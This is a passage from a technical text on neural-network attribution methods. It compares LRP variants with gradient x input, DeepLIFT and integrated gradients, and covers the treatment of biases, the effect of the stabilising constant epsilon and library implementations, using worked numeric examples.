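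Another convention subtracts the bias from the denominator, making it z_k − b_k. The neurons below then receive all of R_k, and the input scores sum to f(x). The scores no longer equal gradient × input, because the ratio that was a binary gate in the proof is now a_k/(z_k − b_k), which equals z_k/(z_k − b_k) for an active neuron. At D this ratio is 3/2, so D sends 9 to A and −3 to B. The input scores are −17 and 22.

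Omitting the bias can cause more serious problems than this example shows. At the input (1, 1.01), the contributions to D add up to only 0.02, while its activation is 1.02, so the gate is 51 even though D is far from switching off. At (1, 0.75), the contributions add up to −0.5 and only the bias keeps D on, so the gate is −1. At this input, A contributes 1.75 to D and receives −3.5 times D's relevance, while B contributes −2.25 and receives 4.5 times D's relevance. If a bias keeps a neuron active when every neuron below it is off, there are no contributions to divide the relevance among, and the rule is undefined.

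It is also possible to spread the bias equally over the N neurons below, so that neuron j's share becomes

(a_j w_jk + b_k/N) / z_k.

For neural networks, Bach and colleagues say only that the relevance left with the bias can go back to the lower neurons if necessary. But in the same work they decompose a support vector machine with a single bias b by adding b/V to the score of each of its V feature dimensions. The COVID-19 study *Machine learning of flow cytometry data reveals the delayed innate immune responses* gives the rule for neural networks with a factor δ in front of b_k/N, and setting δ = 1 conserves the total relevance in each layer.

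In the example, D's bias adds 1/3 to the contributions of A, B and C, which gives each of them an extra 2/3 of relevance. C is inactive and contributed nothing itself, but it now passes −2/9 to x_1 and 8/9 to x_2, even though its ReLU has zero gradient. With biases in the first layer, an input whose value is zero can receive relevance in the same way, so the relevance scores can no longer be written as an input multiplied by a modified gradient.

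| Treatment of the bias | A | B | C | x_1 | x_2 | Bias | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a neuron | 9 | −6 | 0 | −15 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Omitted from the denominator | 12 | −7 | 0 | −17 | 22 | none | 5 |
| Spread equally | 9.67 | −5.33 | 0.67 | −13 | 18 | none | 5 |

LRP-0 therefore equals gradient × input even in a network with biases, provided the denominator is the full pre-activation, including the bias. The common statement that the equality holds only without biases is too strict. The bias terms do have to vanish for the input scores to sum to f(x).

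Including the bias in the denominator changes the total relevance of the ordinary neurons, so conservation holds only if the bias's own share is counted too. Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition on the denominator, but they justify it by saying that conservation requires it, which is not true for the ordinary neurons alone.

### Biases in LRP software

Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes a package for the Julia language whose general rule includes the bias in the denominator but not in the numerator. The inputs get the same scores as they would with a bias neuron, but the package does not store the bias's own share. It also starts the backward pass from 1 instead of the logit. Apart from the effect of the small stabilising constant in the denominator, LRP-0 would give (−3, 3.6) on the biased example. These scores sum to 0.6, and the result would not show that the remaining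 0.4 belongs to D's bias. Rules in the same package can treat biases differently. The flat rule, which sets every weight to one, sets the biases to zero, according to Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*.

Zennit, a PyTorch library, lets the user choose whether to include the bias. Its rules take a list of parameters to set to zero. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* says this option is mostly used to ignore the bias in linear layers. By default, Zennit sets no parameters to zero, so the bias is included. The example's map is therefore (−15, 18) or (−17, 22), depending on this setting.

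Captum, also for PyTorch, applies LRP-ε to linear layers unless the user specifies another rule. It can return a "convergence delta", the output minus the sum of the input scores, as a check on conservation. The documentation attributes a non-zero delta to the stabilising constant ε. Biases that remain in the denominator also produce a non-zero delta, which in the example would be 2 however small ε is. A large delta on a network with biases therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a numerical problem.

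### Reporting the bias terms

If the biases keep their shares of the relevance, a map of the inputs leaves out part of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map complete if the output can be recovered from the map and the input together, and weakly dependent on the input if the map stays the same throughout a linear region. They prove that no map with one score per input has both properties for every piecewise-linear function. With D inputs, the function on each region has D weights and a constant, but the map has only D scores. The gradient stays the same throughout a region but does not include the constant.

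Integrated gradients illustrates the opposite compromise. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. From a zero baseline, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the inputs reverses, although the function is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2 at both points. This happens because integrated gradients divides up the change in output along the whole path, and most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x_2 has the larger weight. Srinivas and Fleuret find the reversal counter-intuitive, but it is a fault only if the scores are supposed to express sensitivity.

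They propose the full-gradient representation, which consists of the input gradient and one term (∂f/∂b_k) b_k for every bias. It has both properties, since each part is constant within a region and the affine formula recovers the output. In the running example, the input gradient is (−15, 9) and the term for D's bias is 2. LRP-0 assigns these same bias terms to the bias neurons, so the representation contains everything in the LRP-0 map when the biases keep their shares.

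The bias terms also address a case where gradient × input fails. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1. At x = 2 its output is 1 but its gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0. The full-gradient representation assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner one. This accounts for the output but does not capture the role of x, which switches the ReLU off by exceeding 1.

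A list with one entry per neuron is hard to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret turn it into an image for convolutional networks. A convolutional filter applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a map that can be enlarged to the size of the input. Their FullGrad method takes the absolute values of these maps and of gradient × input, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and adds them. The result no longer sums to f(x). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, criticises this gap between the theory and the implementation. It adds that the implementation discards the bias terms of fully connected layers and that nobody knows how to adapt FullGrad to tables or text. The exact list can still be computed for a fully connected network, but it can't be turned into an image in this way because a neuron's bias has no position among the inputs.

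*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) studies how far biases can be ignored in image classification and examines their impact in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. It proposes replacing FullGrad's bias attributions with attributions from the hidden activities.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, assign the biases to the inputs. They argue that c is important for correct predictions, and point out that this single number results from the weights and biases of all the layers. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, begins at the output layer. At each layer it combines that layer's bias with the bias term passed down from the layer above, and assigns the result to the nodes that feed the layer. This produces a second map that, together with the gradient, recovers the local affine function.

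Keeping the maps separate avoids mixing the bias with the inputs' own contributions. However, the second map depends on how the algorithm splits each bias, which the affine formula does not determine. In the running example, D's bias contributes 2 to the output. If the algorithm splits it equally among A, B and C and then propagates it down using LRP-0's shares, the inputs receive (2, 0). If it splits the bias among only the active neurons, A and B, they receive (3.33, −1.33). Both results sum to 2, and the function itself provides no reason to prefer either.

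### Training without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, propose removing the biases from the network. Gradient × input then equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline and needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients normally needs between 20 and 300. They wanted a method fast enough to run at every training step, so that the training objective could penalise unwanted attributions.

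The proposal depends on how much accuracy the biases provide. Hesse and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

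The last two columns give the mean relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline. The difference is large in the biased networks because the line from the origin to x crosses region borders. The small differences in the networks without biases come from approximating the integral numerically. In the running example, the line crosses no region border although the network has biases, so integrated gradients gives the same (−15, 18) as gradient × input, and these values sum to f(x) − f(0) = 5 − 2.

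Without biases, VGG-16 loses only marginal accuracy, but the ResNet-50 variant's error rises from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent, an increase of almost a fifth that Hesse and colleagues also call marginal. They also tested a fully connected ReLU network that predicts from 118 medical attributes whether a person will be alive ten years later. When trained repeatedly on samples of 100 people, it performed almost equally well with and without biases.

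When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of images by multiplying them by a positive factor below 1, ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy. The version without biases kept all of its accuracy because it is homogeneous, so the scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But homogeneity also restricts the network, which must output zero for a zero input. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend checking for each model whether it can do without biases. They also concede that an implicit baseline of zero tends to give low scores to features with values near zero, which can be misleading.

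### Moving the zero of the inputs

That concession is related to an objection to every method that multiplies by the input. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant vector m to every input and change the first layer's biases from b_1 to b_1 − W_1 m. The two changes cancel in the first layer's pre-activations, so the new network has the same output and gradient at the shifted input as the old network had at the original input. Gradient × input changes, however, because it now multiplies the gradient by x + m instead of x.

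Subtracting 1 from both inputs in the running example, with D's bias still in place, makes the input (0, 1). Biases of 2, 2 and −1 on A, B and C restore their pre-activations of 3, 1 and −3. The output is still 5 and the gradient still (−15, 9), but gradient × input changes from (−15, 18) to (0, 9). LRP-0 gives the same (0, 9) if the biases keep their shares of the relevance, (0, 5) if they are omitted from the denominators, and (−2, 7) if their shares are spread equally. The shift changes the LRP-0 result under all three conventions. Moving an input's zero, as a switch from Celsius to kelvin does, changes gradient × input, whereas changing only its unit does not.

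Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits with a fully connected network of three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. One version received pixels between 0 and 1 and the other received pixels between −1 and 0, and both reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. The two versions had identical gradient maps, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave different maps for each. They then designed a shift m that made the explanation of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. To find m, they solved (x + m) × gradient = desired map and limited each entry of m to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible.

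They require an attribution to mirror the model's sensitivity to such a shift, a property they call input invariance. This requirement favors the gradient, which satisfies it by construction. An attribution meant to divide up the output has to compare x with a reference point. Gradient × input uses zero, and Kindermans and colleagues describe LRP as using a zero vector too. The shift moves the old zero to m, so a method that still compares with zero explains the same function relative to a different reference point.

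One reply is therefore to choose a reference point x̄ and shift it with the data, so that x − x̄ stays the same. In the example, the old zero becomes (−1, −1), and multiplying the gradient by (0, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 2) restores (−15, 18). Integrated gradients passed the uniform-shift test when its baseline was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the pixels. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. A uniform image of the lowest value is not the shifted version of the original black image, so the checkerboard appeared in the map. The remedy works only if the user knows how the inputs were preprocessed and can say which input stands for "nothing". This is easy for digits on a black background. Kindermans and colleagues expect it to be harder for audio and text, where a misleading map is also harder to spot by eye.

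Another reply is to estimate the reference from the data. PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and others, replaces the input in each neuron's share with a direction a computed from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output. For a linear neuron with weights w and output y,

a = cov[x, y] / (wᵀ cov[x, y]).

PatternAttribution was the only attribution method in the study whose maps did not change under any of the shifts, because it relies on covariances, which stay the same when a constant is added to every input. It estimates these covariances from the training data, so its scores depend on that data as well as on the network and the input.

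Normalising the data before training also removes a constant shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee protection against other transformations. The construction is impossible in networks without biases, since they have no first-layer bias to absorb the shift. The choice of zero still matters in these networks, because they must give every class the same logit when all inputs are zero. An all-zero input is a black image if the network was trained on pixels between 0 and 1, and a white image if it was trained on pixels between −1 and 0.

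## The stabilised rule and the replacement of binary gates by ratios

LRP-0 divides by pre-activations, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. LRP-ε adds a small constant ε to each denominator, which stabilises the division but also changes the scores, because it replaces the binary gates with ratios. Similar ratios appear without any ε when the activation function is not a ReLU, and LRP-0 and gradient × input then give different scores.

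### Dividing by a number near zero

Under LRP-0, a neuron's relevance shrinks as fast as its shares grow when its pre-activation approaches zero. The messages it sends therefore stay finite, as in the distractor example.

A computer may not reproduce this cancellation. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so a sum of many contributions of around 3 can easily be wrong by 10⁻⁶. If the true pre-activation is also about 10⁻⁶, and the LRP program re-adds the contributions in a different order from the forward pass, the new sum may be twice the stored activation or have the opposite sign. Every message from that neuron is then wrong by the same factor. If the new sum is exactly zero, the division fails.

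Ordinary backpropagation avoids the problem because it multiplies by the mask and never computes the quotient. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, count this as an advantage of computing LRP through gradients. A program that applies the rule explicitly needs a stabiliser, whose value they call somewhat arbitrary. The stabiliser can dampen the explanation, most strongly where the denominator is small.

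### The rule and its matrix form

LRP-ε gives neuron j the relevance

R_j = Σ_k a_j w_jk R_k / (z_k + ε sign(z_k)),

where ε is positive and the sign is +1 or −1 (we take +1 at zero). The sign ensures that the constant always moves the denominator away from zero. Without it, a pre-activation of −ε would produce a zero denominator. In a ReLU network the sign matters only at the output, which can be negative, because hidden neurons with negative pre-activations have no relevance to pass on.

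The share matrix is that of LRP-0 with a larger denominator:

T_l = diag(a_(l−1)) W_lᵀ diag(z_l + ε sign(z_l))⁻¹.

In the product of these matrices, the inverse from T_l again meets the activations from T_(l+1). For LRP-0 the two made the activation mask M_l. Now they make a diagonal matrix G_l, whose entry is z/(z + ε) for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. We call these entries ratio gates. At the top, the starting value f(x) no longer cancels the denominator completely and leaves the factor g = |f(x)| / (|f(x)| + ε). The input relevances are

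R_0 = g · diag(x) W_1ᵀ G_1 W_2ᵀ G_2 … G_(L−1) W_Lᵀ.

LRP-ε therefore computes the same product as the gradient, but with ratios in place of the ones in the masks, and then multiplies the result by the input and by g. This also holds for networks with biases if the denominator contains the full pre-activation.

### The running example with ε = 1

The input is again (1, 2), and ε is 1 at every layer, including the output. This ε is far too large to serve only as a safeguard in this network, but it makes the effect easy to see.

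| Neuron | Relevance | Denominator | Gate | Passed on | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| E | −0.75 | 2 | 1/2 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| A | 4.125 | 4 | 3/4 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| B | −2.5 | 2 | 1/2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the stabilised rule, the inputs receive relevances of (−2.72, 4.56), compared with (−15, 18) under LRP-0. Each neuron passes on only the fraction |z|/(|z| + ε) of its relevance, and the rest is absorbed, meaning it disappears from the map. The total relevance in each layer, from the output down, is 3, 2.25, 1.63 and 1.84.

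The total rises in the last step because neurons absorb negative relevance too. A loses 1.03 of its positive relevance and B loses 1.25 of its negative relevance, so the sum increases by 0.22. The total at the inputs is therefore a poor measure of how much the stabiliser has changed the relevances, since large losses of opposite sign can cancel.

The scores also shrink by different factors. The score of x_1 falls to 18 per cent of its LRP-0 value, and that of x_2 to 25 per cent. This happens because the paths from the inputs do not all keep the same share of their weight. For x_1, the path through A and D keeps 3/4 · 2/3 · 3/4 = 37.5 per cent, but the path through B and E, which carries most of the negative score, keeps only 3/4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 18.75 per cent.

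### Small and large values of ε

| ε | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.01 | −14.66 | 17.66 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | −11.99 | 15.02 | 3.03 |
| 1 | −2.72 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| 10 | −0.021 | 0.074 | 0.053 |

If ε is much smaller than the pre-activations, every open gate is approximately 1 − ε/z and the map is close to gradient × input. Each active neuron then absorbs about ε times the derivative of the output with respect to its pre-activation. These derivatives are 1, 2, −1, 3 and −6 for the output, D, E, A and B, and they add up to −1. The network therefore absorbs about −ε in total, and the input relevances sum to slightly more than the output, as the rows for 0.01 and 0.1 show. The stabiliser affects the shares much like a bias of size ε that takes its portion of the relevance but was not part of the forward pass.

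If ε is much larger than the pre-activations, each gate is approximately z/ε, so the activations, scaled by 1/ε, replace the masks. This network has three such factors, so the scores shrink like 1/ε³. Their proportions approach −27 to 138, compared with −15 to 18 without the stabiliser, so x_1 now looks almost irrelevant beside x_2.

A large ε suppresses weakly active neurons, however strongly the output depends on them. In the example these are B and E, both with an activation of 1. B's inputs contribute 3 and −2, and E's contribute −3 and 4. In both neurons, large contributions nearly cancel, which makes the relevances below them large. Suppressing such neurons can reduce noise in the map. But the gate depends only on the size of the pre-activation, so it treats cancellation and weak input alike. A neuron with contributions of 50 and −49.9 has the same gate as a neuron with a single contribution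 of 0.1.

The choice of ε also depends on the scale of the hidden neurons, which the network's function does not determine. Multiplying B's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves both the network's function and the LRP-0 map unchanged. With ε = 1, however, this rescaling raises B's gate from 1/2 to 10/11 and changes the input scores from (−2.72, 4.56) to (−5.79, 6.61).

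The stabiliser removes the jumps that LRP-0 makes where a hidden ReLU switches on or off, because the ratio gate falls continuously to zero with the pre-activation, whereas the binary mask drops from 1 to 0. With x_1 = 1 and ε = 0.01, E's gate is 1/2 at x_2 = 2.198 and reaches 0 at x_2 = 2.2, where E switches off. The map is continuous there but still changes very quickly, and the change becomes more like the original jump as ε shrinks. No gate exceeds 1, but the scores can be large because their bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices.

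Stabilising the output can erase the whole map. Near (3, 5), where the logit is zero, the LRP-0 map approaches (−45, 45), but at that point LRP-ε gives both inputs a score of 0 for any positive ε, because the factor g is zero. A program can avoid this by leaving out g, which multiplies every score equally and so doesn't affect their order.

### The slope to the origin and the slope at the point

Even with a negligible ε, the gates are binary only because the activation function is a ReLU. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for a general activation function φ, LRP uses the ratio φ(z)/z where backpropagation uses the derivative φ′(z). When φ(0) = 0, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to (z, φ(z)), while the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point. Ancona and colleagues describe the ratio as the average gradient of φ between 0 and z. Because it is an average over that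 interval, it approaches φ′(0) as z goes to zero.

For a ReLU the two slopes are equal, but for other functions they can be far apart:

| Activation function | z | φ(z)/z | φ′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| GELU | −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| SiLU | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so its ratio gate is that probability. SiLU multiplies z by a sigmoid, which is its ratio gate. Their derivatives contain an additional term because the multiplier itself changes with z. At z = −1 this term makes GELU's derivative negative while its ratio is still positive, so the two methods send signals of opposite sign through the same neuron. The hyperbolic tangent has nearly saturated at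 z = 2, so its derivative is small, but its ratio is still 0.96/2 = 0.48.

Replacing the ReLUs in the running example with GELUs, while keeping the same weights and no biases, is enough to make LRP-0 and gradient × input differ. At (1, 2) the output becomes 4.00. LRP-0 gives (−8.85, 12.85), which sums to the output, but gradient × input gives (−14.14, 17.35), which sums to only 3.21 because the network is no longer homogeneous.

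The equality between LRP-0 and gradient × input therefore depends on the activation being a ReLU or another function whose pieces lie on lines through the origin. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, note that LRP can be rewritten in terms of gradients under certain architectural constraints, and infer that its explanations inherently capture the same information as gradient-based ones. The inference holds if every activation is a ReLU. For functions whose pieces do not all lie on such lines, the rewritten form contains a modified gradient, which can differ from the real one even in sign.

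### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

Written as a gate, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is

(φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the neuron's pre-activation at the reference input. This is the slope of the line between two points on the activation curve, and LRP's ratio is the special case where the second point is the origin. As noted earlier, the two methods agree if the reference input is zero, the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0.

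DeepLIFT and LRP-0 can give different attributions when a neuron has a bias. If neuron D of the original ReLU network has a bias of −1, its pre-activation is 1 at (1, 2) and −1 at the zero reference, where the ReLU outputs 0. D's gate in DeepLIFT is therefore (1 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 1/2, while LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator keeps a gate of 1. DeepLIFT gives the inputs (−13, 14), which sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at x and at zero. LRP-0 still gives (−15, 18) and assigns the remaining −2 to the bias.

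DeepLIFT also works with activation functions that do not pass through the origin. When a sigmoid's input is near zero, LRP's ratio becomes very large. DeepLIFT with z̄ = 0 first subtracts the sigmoid's value at zero, so its gate is about 0.25, close to the derivative.

The averaging also connects DeepLIFT to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each activation function separately and multiplies the results. Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for average gradients in general, so DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. The approximation was often good in their experiments, and DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

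### LRP by automatic differentiation

Deep-learning software already computes the chain of matrix products in the gradient. To compute LRP with it, we need to change only the factor at each activation function. Ancona and colleagues did this in TensorFlow with a few lines of code that replace the derivative of each activation function with the function's output divided by the sum of its input and ε. Multiplying the result of an ordinary gradient call by the network's input then gives the LRP scores.

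A more recent technique changes the forward pass instead. PyTorch has an operation called detach, which makes automatic differentiation treat a computed number as a constant. Replace φ(z) with

z · [φ(z)/z],

and detach the part in square brackets. The value is still φ(z), so the network's output does not change, but the derivative with respect to z is now the bracket, φ(z)/z. Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and colleagues (2023) with the first use of this strategy, and supply proofs that it reproduces the explicit LRP rules. If z is exactly zero, they suggest setting the output to a constant zero. Nothing is lost, because GELU and SiLU are zero there and the neuron contributes nothing to the layer above.

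The method extends to transformers, which have two further kinds of non-linearity. One is the normalisation layer, which divides activations by their standard deviation or a similar measure of size. LRP for transformers usually holds this divisor constant, which takes one more detach. The other is the product of two computed numbers, such as an attention weight and a component of a vector. Gradient × input would assign the whole relevance of a product to each factor. If the factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, and each factor times its derivative is also 6, so the total relevance doubles.

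One solution is to detach the attention weight, which gives all the relevance to the other factor. AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance equally instead. Arras and colleagues obtain this split by writing the product as the sum of two halves and detaching one of them. The product's value stays at 6, but its derivatives are halved, so each factor receives 3.

They found that their implementation of AttnLRP ran faster than an earlier toolbox, LXT, which computed relevance explicitly at every layer. Over 1,000 sentences and on two types of graphics processor, the median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times for the language model BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times for Llama-3.2-1B. Both programs implement the same rules, so the gain comes from doing less work in the backward pass.

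LXT's documentation now explains the gradient method too, and credits it to Arras and colleagues. *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* derives the method for two linear layers with a SiLU between them. Applying LRP-ε to the linear layers and passing relevance unchanged through the SiLU leaves the two transposed weight matrices with the ratio SiLU(z)/(z + ε) between them, plus a factor at the output. The page then defines a SiLU with an ordinary forward pass and this ratio as its derivative.

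The derivation treats the output factor as 1, which is accurate for the ε of 10⁻¹⁰ in the example code but not for a large ε. In the running example with ε = 1, omitting the factor of 3/4 would give (−3.63, 6.08) instead of (−2.72, 4.56). Like the TensorFlow version, the code also adds ε without matching its sign to that of z. This rarely matters when ε is tiny, but a large ε could produce a zero denominator at a negative pre-activation, where a SiLU, unlike a ReLU, still passes on a signal.

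### The two maps on ConvNeXt-Tiny

In the ConvNeXt-Tiny comparison mentioned earlier, Gibaru and Nyiri used 200 photographs and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between LRP-0 and gradient × input. The network has 18 blocks, each with a layer normalisation and a layer of GELUs, and about 8.6 million GELU neurons in all.

They also tested which map better identified the parts of the image the network used. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blurred them one after another, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant. A good map should make the class score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The area between the two curves is therefore larger for a better map, and would be about zero for a random one. It was 0.216 for LRP-0, the modified gradient, and 0.063 for gradient × input.

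Holding the standard deviations constant in the normalisation layers adds to the gap between the maps. Suppose, for example, that a layer normalises the activations 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the results are 1 and −1. Any pair whose first activation is larger gives the same results, so the derivatives are zero and gradient × input assigns nothing to either activation. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first result is half of the first activation minus half of the second, so LRP-0 assigns 1.5 to the first activation and −0.5 to the second.

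With more activations the individual derivatives are generally not zero, but the activations multiplied by their derivatives still sum to almost zero. This follows from the argument behind Euler's identity, because doubling all the activations doubles their standard deviation and so leaves the normalised values the same, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. ConvNeXt-Tiny has a layer normalisation directly after its first convolution, so gradient × input at that convolution's output sums to almost zero whatever the logit is. LRP-0 avoids this by treating the normalisation as a linear layer.

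The comparison changes both the GELU gates and the treatment of the normalisation layers, so the advantage of 0.216 over 0.063 cannot be attributed to the ratio gates alone. Testing a gradient with the standard deviations detached but the GELU derivatives unchanged would separate the two effects.

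## The rule that propagates only positive contributions

The large scores in the LRP-0 map, −15 and 18 for an output of 3, come from positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. LRP-z+ avoids the cancellation by leaving out the negative contributions. Write [v]⁺ for the positive part of a number v, which is v itself if v is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron k then divides its relevance among only those lower neurons that raised its pre-activation:

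R_j = Σ_k ([a_j w_jk]⁺ / z_k⁺) R_k,

where z_k⁺ is the sum of all the positive contributions to k. The rule also goes by the name α1β0. It follows from deep Taylor decomposition, one of the attempts to derive LRP from a principle, and a separate method called Excitation Backprop uses it too.

### Shares that are true proportions

In matrix form, each step is again R_(l−1) = T_l R_l, where the entries of T_l are the fractions in brackets. Unlike in LRP-0, none of these entries can be negative. Every column sums to 1, so T_l is column-stochastic. If the output is positive, no neuron or input can therefore receive a negative score.

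For an active hidden neuron, the denominator z_k⁺ is positive because it is at least as large as the pre-activation z_k, which is itself positive. A hidden neuron without any positive contribution is inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

In the running network at x = (1, 2), the pass goes as follows.

| Neuron | Relevance | Positive contributions | z⁺ | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 4 from D | 4 | 3 to D |
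| D | 3 | 3 from A | 3 | 3 to A |
| E | 0 | 4 from B | 4 | none |
| A | 3 | 1 from x_1, 2 from x_2 | 3 | 1 to x_1, 2 to x_2 |
| B | 0 | 3 from x_1 | 3 | none |
| C | 0 | 1 from x_1 | 1 | none |

The relevances are (3, 0) in the second hidden layer, (3, 0, 0) in the first and (1, 2) at the inputs. LRP-0 gave (4, −1), (9, −6, 0) and (−15, 18).

E receives no relevance because it lowers the output, which makes its contribution negative. B receives none either, because its only positive contribution goes to E. The weight of 4 between B and E is responsible for most of the network's sensitivity to x_1, but under this rule it affects only the total relevance. Reducing it to 3.5 raises the output to 3.5, and the map becomes (1.17, 2.33), with the same proportions as before.

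The score of x_1 has also changed sign, from −15 under LRP-0 to 1. The negative sign was correct, because setting x_1 to zero raises the output. A reader who takes the positive score as support for the class would be wrong.

The result is stranger when the logit is negative. At (1, 1.2), D is 0.4 and E is 5, so the output is 0.8 − 5 = −4.2. LRP-z+ passes the whole −4.2 to D, which raised the output, and nothing to E, which made it negative. The inputs receive (−1.91, −2.29). The rule therefore makes sense only for a positive logit with at least one positive contribution.

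The rule treats a positive bias as another positive contribution and leaves out a negative bias. With a bias of +1 on D, the output at (1, 2) is 5. D passes three quarters of this to A and assigns the remaining quarter to its bias, so the inputs receive (1.25, 2.5) and the bias receives 1.25.

### Positive weights and ratio gates

Like the other rules, LRP-z+ amounts to the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the positive part of a contribution is the activation times the positive part of the weight. Let W_l⁺ be the matrix W_l with its negative entries set to zero. As with LRP-ε, the activations from one share matrix meet the denominators from the next, and each pair leaves a ratio gate, here z/z⁺ for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the inputs are not negative either, the result is

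R_0 = g · diag(x) W_1⁺ᵀ G_1 W_2⁺ᵀ G_2 … G_(L−1) W_L⁺ᵀ,

where the diagonal matrices G_l contain the ratio gates and g = f(x)/z_L⁺ is the ratio for the output. A negative input contributes positively through a negative weight, so for such an input the first matrix must keep the negative weights instead of the positive ones.

In the example, the ratio is 3/4 for the output, 2/3 and 1/4 for D and E, and 1, 1/3 and 0 for A, B and C. The backward pass starts from the output's positive weights, (2, 0). Multiplying these by the ratios of D and E gives (4/3, 0). The positive weights below then give (4/3, 0, 4/3) for A, B and C, and multiplying by their ratios gives (4/3, 0, 0). Multiplying by W_1⁺ᵀ and by the output's ratio of 3/4 gives a modified gradient of (1, 1), whereas the true gradient is (−15, 9).

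The gate is the share of a neuron's positive input that remains after the negative input is subtracted. Contributions of 50 and −49.9 give a gate of 0.002, while a single contribution of 0.1 gives a gate of 1. LRP-ε does not distinguish these two cases. Unlike the LRP-ε map, the LRP-z+ map does not depend on the scale of the hidden neurons, because rescaling a neuron multiplies z and z⁺ by the same factor.

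Gibaru and Nyiri show that, because all the factors are non-negative, an input's relevance for a positive output is at most the input's absolute value times a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. The modified gradient still varies within a linear region because the ratios depend on the pre-activations.

### Continuity where a neuron switches

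LRP-0 jumps at a switching point because a neuron's shares grow without limit while its relevance shrinks to zero. Under LRP-z+, the neuron's relevance still shrinks with its activation, but its shares stay between 0 and 1. The messages it sends therefore shrink to zero too, so there is no jump when the neuron switches off.

For the distractor neuron f(x) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the LRP-z+ map is (0.01, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 0) at (0.99, 1). It changes by no more than the output, whereas both LRP-0 scores jumped by about 1. In the running network, neuron E switches off at (1, 2.2), and the LRP-z+ map approaches (1.5, 3.3) from both sides of that point. The reason is simpler here, since E has no relevance on either side.

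Gibaru and Nyiri prove continuity at a point where a single ReLU switches, provided that no input is zero and that the output and the active hidden neurons all have positive contributions. The result does not extend to max-pooling. A pooling unit passes all its relevance to its largest input, so under every rule the relevance jumps when another input becomes the largest.

In their noise test on VGG-16, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which switched 176 of 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the winner in 2,785 pooling windows. The median change in the map, measured by the sum of absolute differences, was 1.5 per cent for LRP-0 and 0.06 per cent for LRP-z+. The direction of this difference agrees with the theorem, but the test does not isolate the effect of the ReLUs because the pooling winners changed too.

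### Why long products approach rank 1

Non-negative proportions have a drawback that worsens with depth. In a simple example, every layer uses the column-stochastic matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). One pass starts with all the relevance on the first of two neurons, and another starts with all of it on the second, as if explaining two different classes.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference per entry |
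|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
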